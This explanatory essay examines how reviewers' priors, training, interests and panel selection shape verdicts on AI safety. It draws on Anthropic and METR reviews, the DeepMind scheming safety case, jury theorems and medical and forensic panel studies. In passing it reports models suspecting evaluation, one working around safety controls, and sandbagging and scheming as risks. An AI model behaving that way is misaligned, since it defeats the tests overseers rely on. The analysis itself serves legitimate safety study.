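# How reviewers' worldviews shape verdicts on whether an AI is safe

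## What is a safety verdict, and who gives it?

A safety verdict is a judgement about whether an AI system, an AI answer or a developer's practice is acceptably safe. The AI company Anthropic gave one on September 1, 2026, when it released its newest language model and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend) as "low". Until that August its rating had been "very low". In its *System Card* (2026), the test results released with the model, Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It changed the rating because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

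So "low" was a judgment that people at Anthropic made after weighing a large body of test results and some news. Someone else might have judged the same material differently, perhaps partly because of their worldview. A worldview is a connected set of general beliefs and values about how technology, society and risk work, which a person forms before seeing the evidence.

### The main kinds of verdict

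The safety verdict with the most direct consequences is a developer's decision to release its own model. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on the September model. They had scores from automated tests, ratings from biologists and chemists who had tried to get the model to help with weapons, and records of how it behaved when employees used it. In deciding whether the model could replace its own researchers, the company gave the most weight to the informal judgment of employees, who had been working with the model every day and did not think it came close.

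Outsiders had a smaller role. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic says such input "contributes" to the launch decision, so the decision remains Anthropic's.

A release verdict can also come with conditions. The general public got the September model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations could get it as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards. Who makes the final decision varies by company and is sometimes hard to establish. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's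 *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Outsiders may review the developer's safety case before or after a release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has one main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Smaller claims, each supported by test results or further reasoning, should together establish the main one.

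The top claim is either true or false, but a reader can be more or less confident in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats that confidence as a probability. If a fragment of a safety case has seven independent components, all of which must hold, a reader has to be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. Few judgements about what an AI system will do next year deserve that much confidence. To decide what counts as "unacceptable", a reviewer also needs a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that he or she will accept. Neither this arithmetic nor any test of the model can supply one. The executives who make the final decision may, as Barrett and colleagues point out, have a limited technical background, so they depend on someone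 else to tell them how strong the argument is.

An outside reviewer's verdict is about the argument, and it can differ from a verdict about the danger. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as a safety case and cover all its models at once. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of one report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR reviewed the next report in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

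Such reviewers have widely varying access to information. For the November review, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and much other confidential data, and kept the right to redact what METR published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six part-time reviewers who worked mainly from public documents and could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in any release decision. Such reviewers cannot stop a release, but they can embarrass a developer by exposing a weak argument, and the developer may write a better one next time.

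Some verdicts cover a whole company. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts used public material and a company survey to give nine developers letter grades, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades. A poor grade does not oblige a company to do anything, but customers, journalists and legislators can read it. Not all company-wide assessments end in a grade. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies.

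A scientific panel's report is less focused on any particular product. The panel's members, such as those of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, read published research and judge how serious a class of risk is and how good the evidence for it is. Governments can base laws on the report or ignore it.

At the other extreme is the label that a paid rater puts on a single AI answer. Anthropic finds these raters through data-work platforms. They choose between rival answers, check answers for safety and try to provoke bad ones. A rater typically sees a prompt, one or two answers and some written instructions. One label has almost no effect by itself, but developers use labels in bulk to train a model towards some answers and away from others, and to score it on safety tests. The raters' ideas of what is harmful can therefore influence a release decision even if no executive has looked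 at any of their labels.

### Some names for the people who judge

Researchers who study these verdicts sort reviewers under a few labels. An insider builds or studies the technology being judged, or works for its developer. In forecasting studies, a domain expert is a participant whom the organisers chose for knowledge of the subject, such as a virologist for questions about engineered pandemics. A superforecaster is a participant they chose for a record of accurate short-range predictions, usually on politics and economics, and may know very little about AI. The labels overlap, so an engineer at an AI company who joins a forecasting study about AI is both an insider and a domain expert.

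When a panel has to produce one number, its organisers may use the Delphi method. Each member gives an estimate anonymously, reads the others' reasons, and estimates again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. Barrett and colleagues describe a variant in which language models simulate all the experts. This variant is attractive because another team can rerun it, which is hard to do with a human panel.

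### Worldview, training, interest and selection

People who dislike a safety verdict often call the reviewer biased without saying what kind of bias they mean. The word can refer to a worldview, professional training, a financial or career interest, or the way the panel was picked. All of these can affect the same reviewer's verdict. For example, an engineer at an AI company might have a degree in machine learning, own shares in the company, and have taken the job because she expected the technology to turn out well. If she calls a model safe, it is hard to know which of these led her to that verdict.

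Worldview affects what a reviewer takes a result to mean. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that they voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models did. Suppose such a model then behaves well in testing. Two reviewers with the same degree and the same employer could interpret that result differently. A reviewer who believes that new technologies nearly always fail in small and visible ways first will probably find the good behaviour reassuring, while one who thinks a capable system might behave well only under observation will give it much less weight.

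Training affects what a reviewer notices. In an exercise Anthropic ran for its September release, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered pathogen. Specialists noticed that several of the resistance genes acted on connected pathways, which forced a trade-off that the model had not flagged. A biologist from another field could easily have passed the plan, whatever their opinion of AI. Reviewers with the same training can still disagree. Three chemistry experts rated how much help the same model would give to someone developing weapons. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

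Interest is what a reviewer stands to gain or lose from the verdict. Anthropic earns money when customers use its models, which gives it a reason to find them safe, though it also has some reason to be careful because a disaster would be ruinous. Outside evaluators have milder conflicts of interest. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated Mythos 5.2 without pay, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator in that position also needs the developer's goodwill if it wants access to the next model. Reviewers can also have an interest in finding danger. A researcher who has built a reputation on warnings, for example, has something to lose if the danger turns out to be small.

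The choice of reviewers can shape a safety verdict before the review begins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, has a section on how to select outside reviewers for its risk reports. Even if every reviewer selected through such a process were honest, competent and free of financial ties, the panel could still lean one way. Someone who thinks no company should be building these models may never get an invitation, or may refuse to work under the developer's redaction terms.

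Distinguishing these influences matters because addressing one can leave the others unchanged. Requiring reviewers to declare their payments reveals their financial interests but not their worldviews. Adding a chemist to a panel of computer scientists broadens the panel's training, but its worldview may hardly change if the same organiser picks a like-minded friend.

### Why having a worldview is not the same as being biased

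Reviewers need prior beliefs about AI to judge whether a model is safe. Tests cover a limited number of situations, and a released model will meet vastly more, so reviewers can only predict its behaviour from test results by relying on beliefs about how these systems generally behave. For example, according to the September release, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model doing things such as working around safety controls, apparently to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Whether a reviewer sees that as a trivial fault rate or an early symptom of something worse depends on what they already think about where such behaviour comes from and whether it grows as models improve.

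A reviewer's starting point is called a prior, which is the probability they give to a claim before seeing the evidence under review. Developers also rely on priors, and sometimes say so. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first claim about how the company's models currently behave is headed "Prior expectations". The topics under that heading include the company's experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates.

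The problem remains even when reviewers have more access to evidence. METR's staff saw a large amount of confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain.

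To support a charge of bias, a critic therefore needs some sign, beyond the reviewer's prior opinions, that the reviewer repeatedly errs in one direction or keeps a verdict that the evidence should have changed. A mistaken worldview can cause such errors, but to show that it has, the critic must look at the reviewer's record or the facts of the case.

A reviewer who accepts some of a company's safety verdicts and rejects others is probably not judging from distrust alone, though the reviewer may still be wrong about any of them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a response to the November models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) bluntly criticised Anthropic's methods and called its risk judgements "a function of vibes". Even so, he agreed that the new model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. He rejected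 its verdict on automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic had said that a sustained doubling was one of the signs it was looking for.

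## How can two reviewers read the same evidence and disagree?

Two honest reviewers can read the same test results and reach opposite safety verdicts. To reach a verdict, each reviewer must first decide what harm is at issue, how likely it seemed before the tests, how far the results should change that estimate, who has to prove what, and how much risk is tolerable.

All of these decisions came up when six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both. In *Lessons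 from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit but found important gaps in it.

### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In a separate paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers thought nobody could review the claim without a definition, so they wrote their own, defining severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based the figures on a New York AI safety law (the RAISE Act) and a British government scale for security risks.

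How the reviewers defined severe harm affected what they found. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers' main counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which required no stealth. A faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If severe harm starts at $1 billion, the outage qualifies and weakens DeepMind's premise. A reader who reserves the term for events that damage humanity as a whole could still accept the premise. The reviewers' other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, doesn't meet even their own definition.

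The reviewers also had to guess how widely Google would use the model. DeepMind had written its case for "internal deployment", which could mean one research lab or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control of Android, Chrome and Search. A reviewer who assumes the whole of Google will see many more ways for things to go wrong.

### Starting from different priors

The reviewers rated how plausible various routes to disaster were, using words rather than a numerical prior. For example, they rated a model disabling safeguards "medium–high" and one helping to make a bioweapon "low". They made these ratings partly to decide how strong DeepMind's argument needed to be. A reviewer who found the same routes far-fetched would have accepted a weaker argument.

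Numbers make the effect of a prior easier to see. Suppose one reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is seriously dangerous, and another puts the chance at 20%. They read the same test results and agree that such results are five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. To update, each reviewer turns the prior into odds and divides by five:

- The first reviewer starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 1 to 495, which is a probability of about 0.2%.
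- The second starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 20, or about 4.8%.

If both reviewers refuse to release a model with more than a 1% chance of serious danger, the first approves this one and the second blocks it, even though they have the same evidence and agree on how strong it is. To get down to 1%, the second reviewer would need results about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

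The first reviewer ends up more confident but has learned less from the tests. Her belief that the model is safe rose from 99% to 99.8%, while her colleague's rose from 80% to about 95%. Barrett, who also led the DeepMind review, and colleagues point out that a high final probability may only reflect a high prior, and suggest looking at the change instead. So when a reviewer reports being almost certain that a model is safe, it helps to know how certain they were before seeing any results.

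### How much a test result is worth

The imaginary reviewers agreed on five, but real reviewers often won't. That number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To estimate it, a reviewer has to imagine how a dangerous model would have behaved in the same tests.

The six reviewers considered giving likelihood ratios for DeepMind's tests but decided against it because the judgements involved were "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead they used verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. A reviewer more confident that test performance carries over to real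 use could have rated the support for both claims as moderate, and ended up much closer to DeepMind's position.

Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts from the same results because they disagree about which tests resemble each other. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three. Suppose, for illustration, that each distinct test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety. Eleven independent tests would give a combined ratio of about 86, and three would give about 3.4. A reviewer who starts at a 20% chance of danger would end at 0.3% with eleven tests and 6.9% with three.

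A poor score also has several possible explanations. Gemini may not have noticed the configuration file, or it may have noticed but lacked the persistence or technical skill to do anything about it. It may also have noticed and chosen not to act. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". The reviewers objected that DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility but offered no argument for ruling it out. The weight of that objection depends on how likely one already thought a model like Gemini was to sandbag. A reviewer's prior beliefs therefore affect the result through both the starting estimate and the reading of the scores.

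### Who has to prove what

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, to counter the tendency of people who write safety cases to look for confirmation. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the original. In these they argued only that DeepMind had not justified its claim that severe harm couldn't happen, not that it would happen. In the counter-case about DeepMind's tests, they treated a single strong enough objection as sufficient.

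Under that rule, unresolved doubt counts against the developer. A reviewer who wanted positive evidence that Gemini was dangerous would have found much less to criticize in the same documents. There is a good argument for the stricter rule, since the developer knows the most about the system and profits from releasing it. But nobody can rule out every failure in a system this complicated, so a determined critic will always find something to object to.

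Six people looking for faults will probably find more of them than six neutral readers would, so the length of their list is weak evidence about the model. But anyone can check the individual faults against DeepMind's paper.

The reviewers also chose how demanding to be. They were unsure whether the case was meant to support a release or was only research, and they applied the standard for a release. Much of that standard came from industries such as aviation and car-making, where a safety case includes hazard logs and numerical risk targets. DeepMind had published neither, which would be a minor omission in a research paper.

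### How much risk is acceptable

The reviewers wrote that engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. No known method can show this by black-box testing alone, which observes what a system does without examining how it works inside. Anyone who holds AI to that standard will reject a case like DeepMind's whatever the scores are.

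That figure is hard to apply to AI. In aviation it is usually a rate per hour of flight, and a language model has no obvious equivalent. Car and aircraft makers can look up how much rigour they need in an industry standard. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of frontier AI had no such standard and had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

A reviewer can set a threshold by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the reviewer should approve only when the chance of danger is below 1%. If it would be 19 times as bad, the threshold rises to 5%, and the more worried of the two imaginary reviewers, who puts the chance at 4.8%, would approve the release after all. The harm of a needless delay depends on what the reviewer thinks the model is good for, who would benefit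 from it and what a competitor would do in the meantime.

### Small doubts in a long argument

Reviewers can nearly agree about every step of a safety case and still disagree widely about the whole. In Barrett and colleagues' seven-part example, 99.3% confidence in each part gave 95% confidence overall. With 97% confidence in each part, the same multiplication gives only about 81%. Few people could explain why they were 97% sure of something rather than 99.3%.

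Multiplying the confidence levels for each part assumes that the parts fail independently, which may be wrong. The seven parts come from an argument that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues observe that the company might use the same staff and budget to monitor attacks, revise the safety case and shut the model down, so a failure in one part makes failures in others more likely. With each part at 97%, the overall confidence would be 97% if all seven always failed together and 79% if no two ever did. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every part but differ by up to 18 points in their overall confidence because they disagree about how the parts are connected.

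The choice of method makes more difference when confidence is lower. With invented figures for the same argument, Barrett and colleagues got about 20% by multiplying and zero by a more cautious method that adds up all the doubts. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because spelling out an assumption adds a doubt to the total even though the argument already relied on that assumption. The inventors of these methods advise against taking the absolute numbers seriously and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak points.

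### From one reviewer to a panel

It might seem that a panel would average these differences away, but this depends on who is in the pool. Suppose reviewers are either lenient or strict, always vote according to type, and 60% of the pool is lenient. An organiser draws nine members at random. The chance that at least five are lenient is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

which comes to about 73%. The same model, with the same test results, would pass nearly three times in four and fail the rest of the time, depending only on the draw. If 40% of the pool were lenient, it would pass about 27% of the time.

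A bigger panel makes the outcome more predictable but not more accurate. With 101 members from the first pool, the chance of a lenient majority is about 98%. Real reviewers are less rigid and can change their minds, but the example shows why a random draw doesn't make a panel neutral. The draw reproduces the balance of a pool that somebody had to choose.

The verdict can also depend on which question the reviewers are asked. Suppose nine reviewers judge a safety case that rests on three claims, all of which must hold. Three reject only claim A, three reject only claim B, and three reject only claim C. If the chair asks for a vote on each claim, every claim passes by six to three. If the chair asks whether the whole case succeeds, all nine say no. The chair could therefore get either verdict from the same reviewers with the same opinions. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma,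 and it can arise whenever a group votes on connected questions.

### When more reviewers help

The classic argument for large panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and assumes that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. It also assumes that members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under those conditions, adding members (keeping the number odd) makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the panel grows.

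If each member is right 60% of the time, a panel of nine is right about 73% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. These figures match those for the lenient pool because the calculation is the same, although the 60% is accuracy in Condorcet's case and a leaning in the other. A majority vote amplifies either one, and nobody can tell which from the vote count.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods. The lecture slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* give the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. AI reviewers who learned the subject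 from the same papers and read the same developer's test results may well be in a similar position.

When reviewers share the same evidence, its quality limits how accurate their panel can be. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. They proved that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. More jurors can make the interpretation of the evidence more reliable, but they can't improve the evidence itself. If there is a 10% chance that a model's test results would mislead even an ideal reader, perhaps because the model was sandbagging, then a panel of competent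 reviewers cannot have more than a 90% chance of reaching the correct verdict, however large the panel is.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation r, then n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

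independent experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes how they got there: they asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same amount of uncertainty. Nine reviewers with r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. Doubling the panel to 18 raises this only to about 1.9, and no number of extra members would take it past 2. Nine reviewers with r = 0.1 count as five. An organiser with a panel of like-minded people would therefore gain far more by replacing some of them with people who make different mistakes than by adding more of the same. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may give only as much information as two or three independent ones, which would mean a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.44.

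The formula is at best a rough guide. It describes averaging numerical estimates, so it fits yes-or-no votes only loosely. It also treats all members as equally accurate, but replacing a member with someone who thinks differently and knows much less could make the panel worse. Finally, the correlation that matters is between members' errors rather than their opinions, and measuring it requires questions with known answers, of which there are few about AI catastrophes.

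In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert estimates with true answers that later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. Yet people tend to treat agreement as a sign of quality when they have no better measure.

Even when panel members judge independently, a bare majority is weaker evidence than it appears. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) discusses Condorcet's result that a verdict's reliability depends on the members' competence and the margin between the two sides, not on the panel's size. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely at the start and each member is right 60% of the time, a 5–4 vote is also right 60% of the time, the same as one member's opinion, and so is a 51–50 vote. A 7–2 vote is right about 88% of the time, and a unanimous vote of nine about 97%. A panel that announces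 only which side won therefore leaves out much of what its members learned.

### When disagreement is a sign of error

All of these theorems assume that a correct answer exists. Some questions plainly have one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an ambiguous question leaves the standard of correctness ambiguous too. "Is this model acceptably safe?" combines a factual question about how likely some harm is with a value question about how much risk is too much. Reviewers who disagree only about the second may both have interpreted the test results correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether value questions have correct answers, but even if such answers exist, more testing of the model won't reveal them.

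Reviewers can also reasonably disagree about a probability when the evidence is thin and their experience differs. Their disagreement should shrink as independent evidence comes in. A second, independent set of results, as strong as the first, would lower the more worried imaginary reviewer's estimate from 4.8% to just under 1%, and the two would then agree to release. If real reviewers remain far apart after several such results, they probably disagree about how much weight the results deserve. They could then look for a test whose outcome they predict differently.

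Other disagreements do point to a mistake. Someone who is 97% confident in each of seven independent parts cannot also be 95% confident in the whole, and someone who counts three tests as eleven is claiming evidence that does not exist. It is also a mistake to become more worried whatever the tests show. If one result raises the probability of danger, the opposite result must lower it. So a reviewer who finds poor stealth scores alarming, because the model might be sandbagging, must be prepared to find good stealth scores reassuring, and hardly anyone would. A reviewer who wouldn't can consistently say that poor scores are no comfort, but not that they make danger more likely. An optimist breaks the same rule by taking every good result as proof of safety and dismissing every bad one as a glitch.

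## Does changing a panel's members change its verdict?

To find out how much a verdict depends on the panel, researchers have to show the same evidence to different people. The best studies of this kind come from medicine, law and social science. None of those described here involved AI, but their participants, like AI safety reviewers, had to judge evidence that allowed more than one conclusion.

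### Surgeons and other doctors

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens an artery in the neck and clears out fatty deposits to reduce the patient's risk of a stroke, but the operation can also cause one. Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991), in *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, found that 9.8% of patients in three parts of the United States died within 30 days of the operation or left hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. They concluded that where complications were that common, the operation was almost certainly not worth the risk, even for patients who otherwise seemed good candidates.

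RAND, the American research organisation that published that study, uses panels of doctors to decide which patients should have an operation. Its staff summarise the research and write a long list of "indications", which are detailed descriptions of types of patient. Nine experts then rate each indication from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the expected benefit exceeds the risk by enough to make the operation worth doing, and 3 or less means that the operation is inappropriate. The experts discuss their ratings and rate again, and the median becomes the panel's rating. Organisers normally mix academics with practising clinicians so that no specialty dominates, as *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains.

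Leape, Park and colleagues (1992), in *Group Judgments of Appropriateness*, compared a mixed panel of this kind with an all-surgeon panel. The surgeons rated 24% of the indications for carotid surgery as appropriate, and the mixed panel rated 14% as appropriate. The researchers then applied both sets of ratings to 1,302 past operations. Of these, 70% were appropriate by the surgeons' ratings and 38% by the mixed panel's, a difference of roughly 400 patients.

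The gap is much wider for operations than for indications because the list gives a rare type of patient the same weight as a common one. The two panels must have disagreed mainly about the types of patient surgeons operated on most often. Looking only at the list would therefore greatly understate how much the choice of panel mattered.

The two panels had nearly identical rates of "inappropriate with agreement", the label for cases where members largely agreed that the operation was a bad idea. But the surgeons were more willing to approve the operation in cases that the mixed panel found uncertain or couldn't agree on.

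This was still a comparison of one panel with one other, and any two groups of nine doctors will differ somewhat. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) partly avoided this problem by comparing members of a single panel. Its nine members had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's largest artery. Three of them were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' ratings of whether surgery was appropriate averaged 5.1, and the other six members' averaged 4.5. On whether surgery was necessary, a stronger claim, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8. These were final ratings, so the difference remained after any discussion among the members.

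A gap of 0.6 on a nine-point scale is modest, but the panel's verdict depends on the median rating. That rating will usually come from another specialty when three of the nine members are surgeons, but would usually come from a surgeon if five were. Herrin and colleagues used the split to explain why RAND's panel had been so much less favourable to surgery than the guidelines from vascular surgeons' societies. They also warned that a panel's summary rating can hide marked disagreement between well-defined groups.

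Studies of other procedures have also generally found that doctors who perform a procedure are more inclined to call it appropriate. *Appropriateness of Cholecystectomy in the United Kingdom* (Scott and Black, 1991) found this for gallbladder removal by comparing a panel of surgeons with a mixed panel.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the surgeons' enthusiasm comes from interest, worldview or training. Surgeons also know things other doctors don't. A skilled surgeon may have a complication rate well below 9.8% and rate cases with that lower figure in mind. If so, the ratings are accurate for that surgeon's own patients but too favorable for the average patient.

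### Which carotid panel was right?

Clinical trials can sometimes settle such disputes in medicine. In the 1990s, several research groups published randomized trials comparing carotid surgery with nonsurgical treatment. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, checked a panel's earlier ratings against these trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. Those 44 covered almost 30% of the carotid operations performed in 1981.

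This was probably the mixed panel, and its record is very good for people who were partly guessing. But the record doesn't show that the surgeons were wrong, because the two panels may well have agreed about many of the 44 indications, particularly if these included the clearest cases. To tell which panel judged better, we would need indications on which they disagreed and which a trial later settled. The trials also left about 70% of the operations unchecked, even though trials are feasible in this field.

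### Experts who think one side has hired them

Surgeons differ from other doctors in so many ways that it is hard to isolate any one influence. Among courtroom experts, psychologists have isolated the influence of being hired by one side. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often testify in American courts about how dangerous an offender is, and one side has usually hired them. If the prosecution's experts give higher risk scores than the defence's, the cause could be an allegiance effect, meaning that being hired by one side shifts an expert's judgement towards it. It could also be a selection effect, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

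For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic experts to score the same offenders' files on two widely used risk scales. They led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

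The largest difference had an effect size, or d, of 0.85. The formula is

d = (mean score on one side − mean score on the other) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary among experts on the same side. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average expert on the prosecution side scored an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence side did. Or pick one expert at random from each side: the prosecution's would give the higher score about 73% of the time. Because 0.85 was the top of the range, the other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues attributed the effect only to "some" experts.

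The researchers chose at random which side each expert would seem to be working for, which rules out selection as an explanation. Strict and lenient experts were about equally likely to end up on either side, and the usual statistical tests allow for any chance imbalance among the 108 people. Both groups also had the same files, so the only systematic difference was who the experts believed had hired them. We can't tell from the experiment whether they wanted to please a client, hoped for more work or simply started looking for evidence on "their" side.

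McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old, an alleged abuse victim. They randomly varied which side had asked for the expert's help and whether the interviewer had asked leading questions. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the experts favoured the side that had hired them when they chose what to emphasise in testimony, but only if the interview was reasonably sound. The article's title suggests the opposite. When the interview was bad, experts on both sides concentrated on its faults. Which side had hired them made no significant difference to how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview.

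So an expert can give a fair overall rating and still write a slanted report. McAuliff and Arter also found that experts were more willing to testify when the evidence favored the side asking them. When lawyers hire experts in real cases, this would add a selection effect to the allegiance effect, even if the lawyers didn't shop around.

### Does ideology change statistical results?

A reviewer's politics might have a similar effect even when nobody has hired the reviewer. The most direct test so far began as a study with a different purpose, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and many colleagues gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams' results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs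 barely predicted what they found, and more than 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) re-examined 71 of these teams and reached a different conclusion. Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. They compared the teams' estimates of how much public support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

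Pro-immigration teams' estimates were 8.5 percentage points higher than anti-immigration teams' estimates, after adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. That gap is big, given that the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of all 1,253 estimates were only about 12 points apart.

Borjas and Breznau thought that ideology affected the results through the teams' choices of method. A team had to decide, for instance, which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving each year. Combinations of five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Borjas and Breznau thought this also explained why the 2022 analysis, which had adjusted for the teams' methods, found no effect of ideology. If ideology changes the results by changing the methods, comparing only teams with similar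 methods hides the effect.

In the original experiment, other participants had graded each team's method without knowing which team had used it or what that team had found. Moderate teams got the best average grades, and pro-immigration teams got the worst. Borjas and Breznau suggested that ideology might lower the quality of research, though they admitted that graders may prefer conventional methods, which are not always right.

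#### The reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but argued that they depended on a coding error in the adjustment for discipline. This adjustment in effect compares each team only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Four teams were alone in their categories, and their 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the teams as the 2022 paper had done.

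Auspurg and Brüderl also had a more general objection, which was that a clear link between ideology and results appeared only after the adjustment for discipline. This can happen for good reasons. If sociologists tended to favour immigration and also tended to use methods that give negative estimates, the two tendencies would partly cancel out until someone compared sociologists with each other. But Auspurg and Brüderl argued that such patterns are rare and more often mean that the statistical model is wrong, so the researcher should explain why discipline would have this effect. They said the original paper had not done so. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, the original model and two closely related ones.

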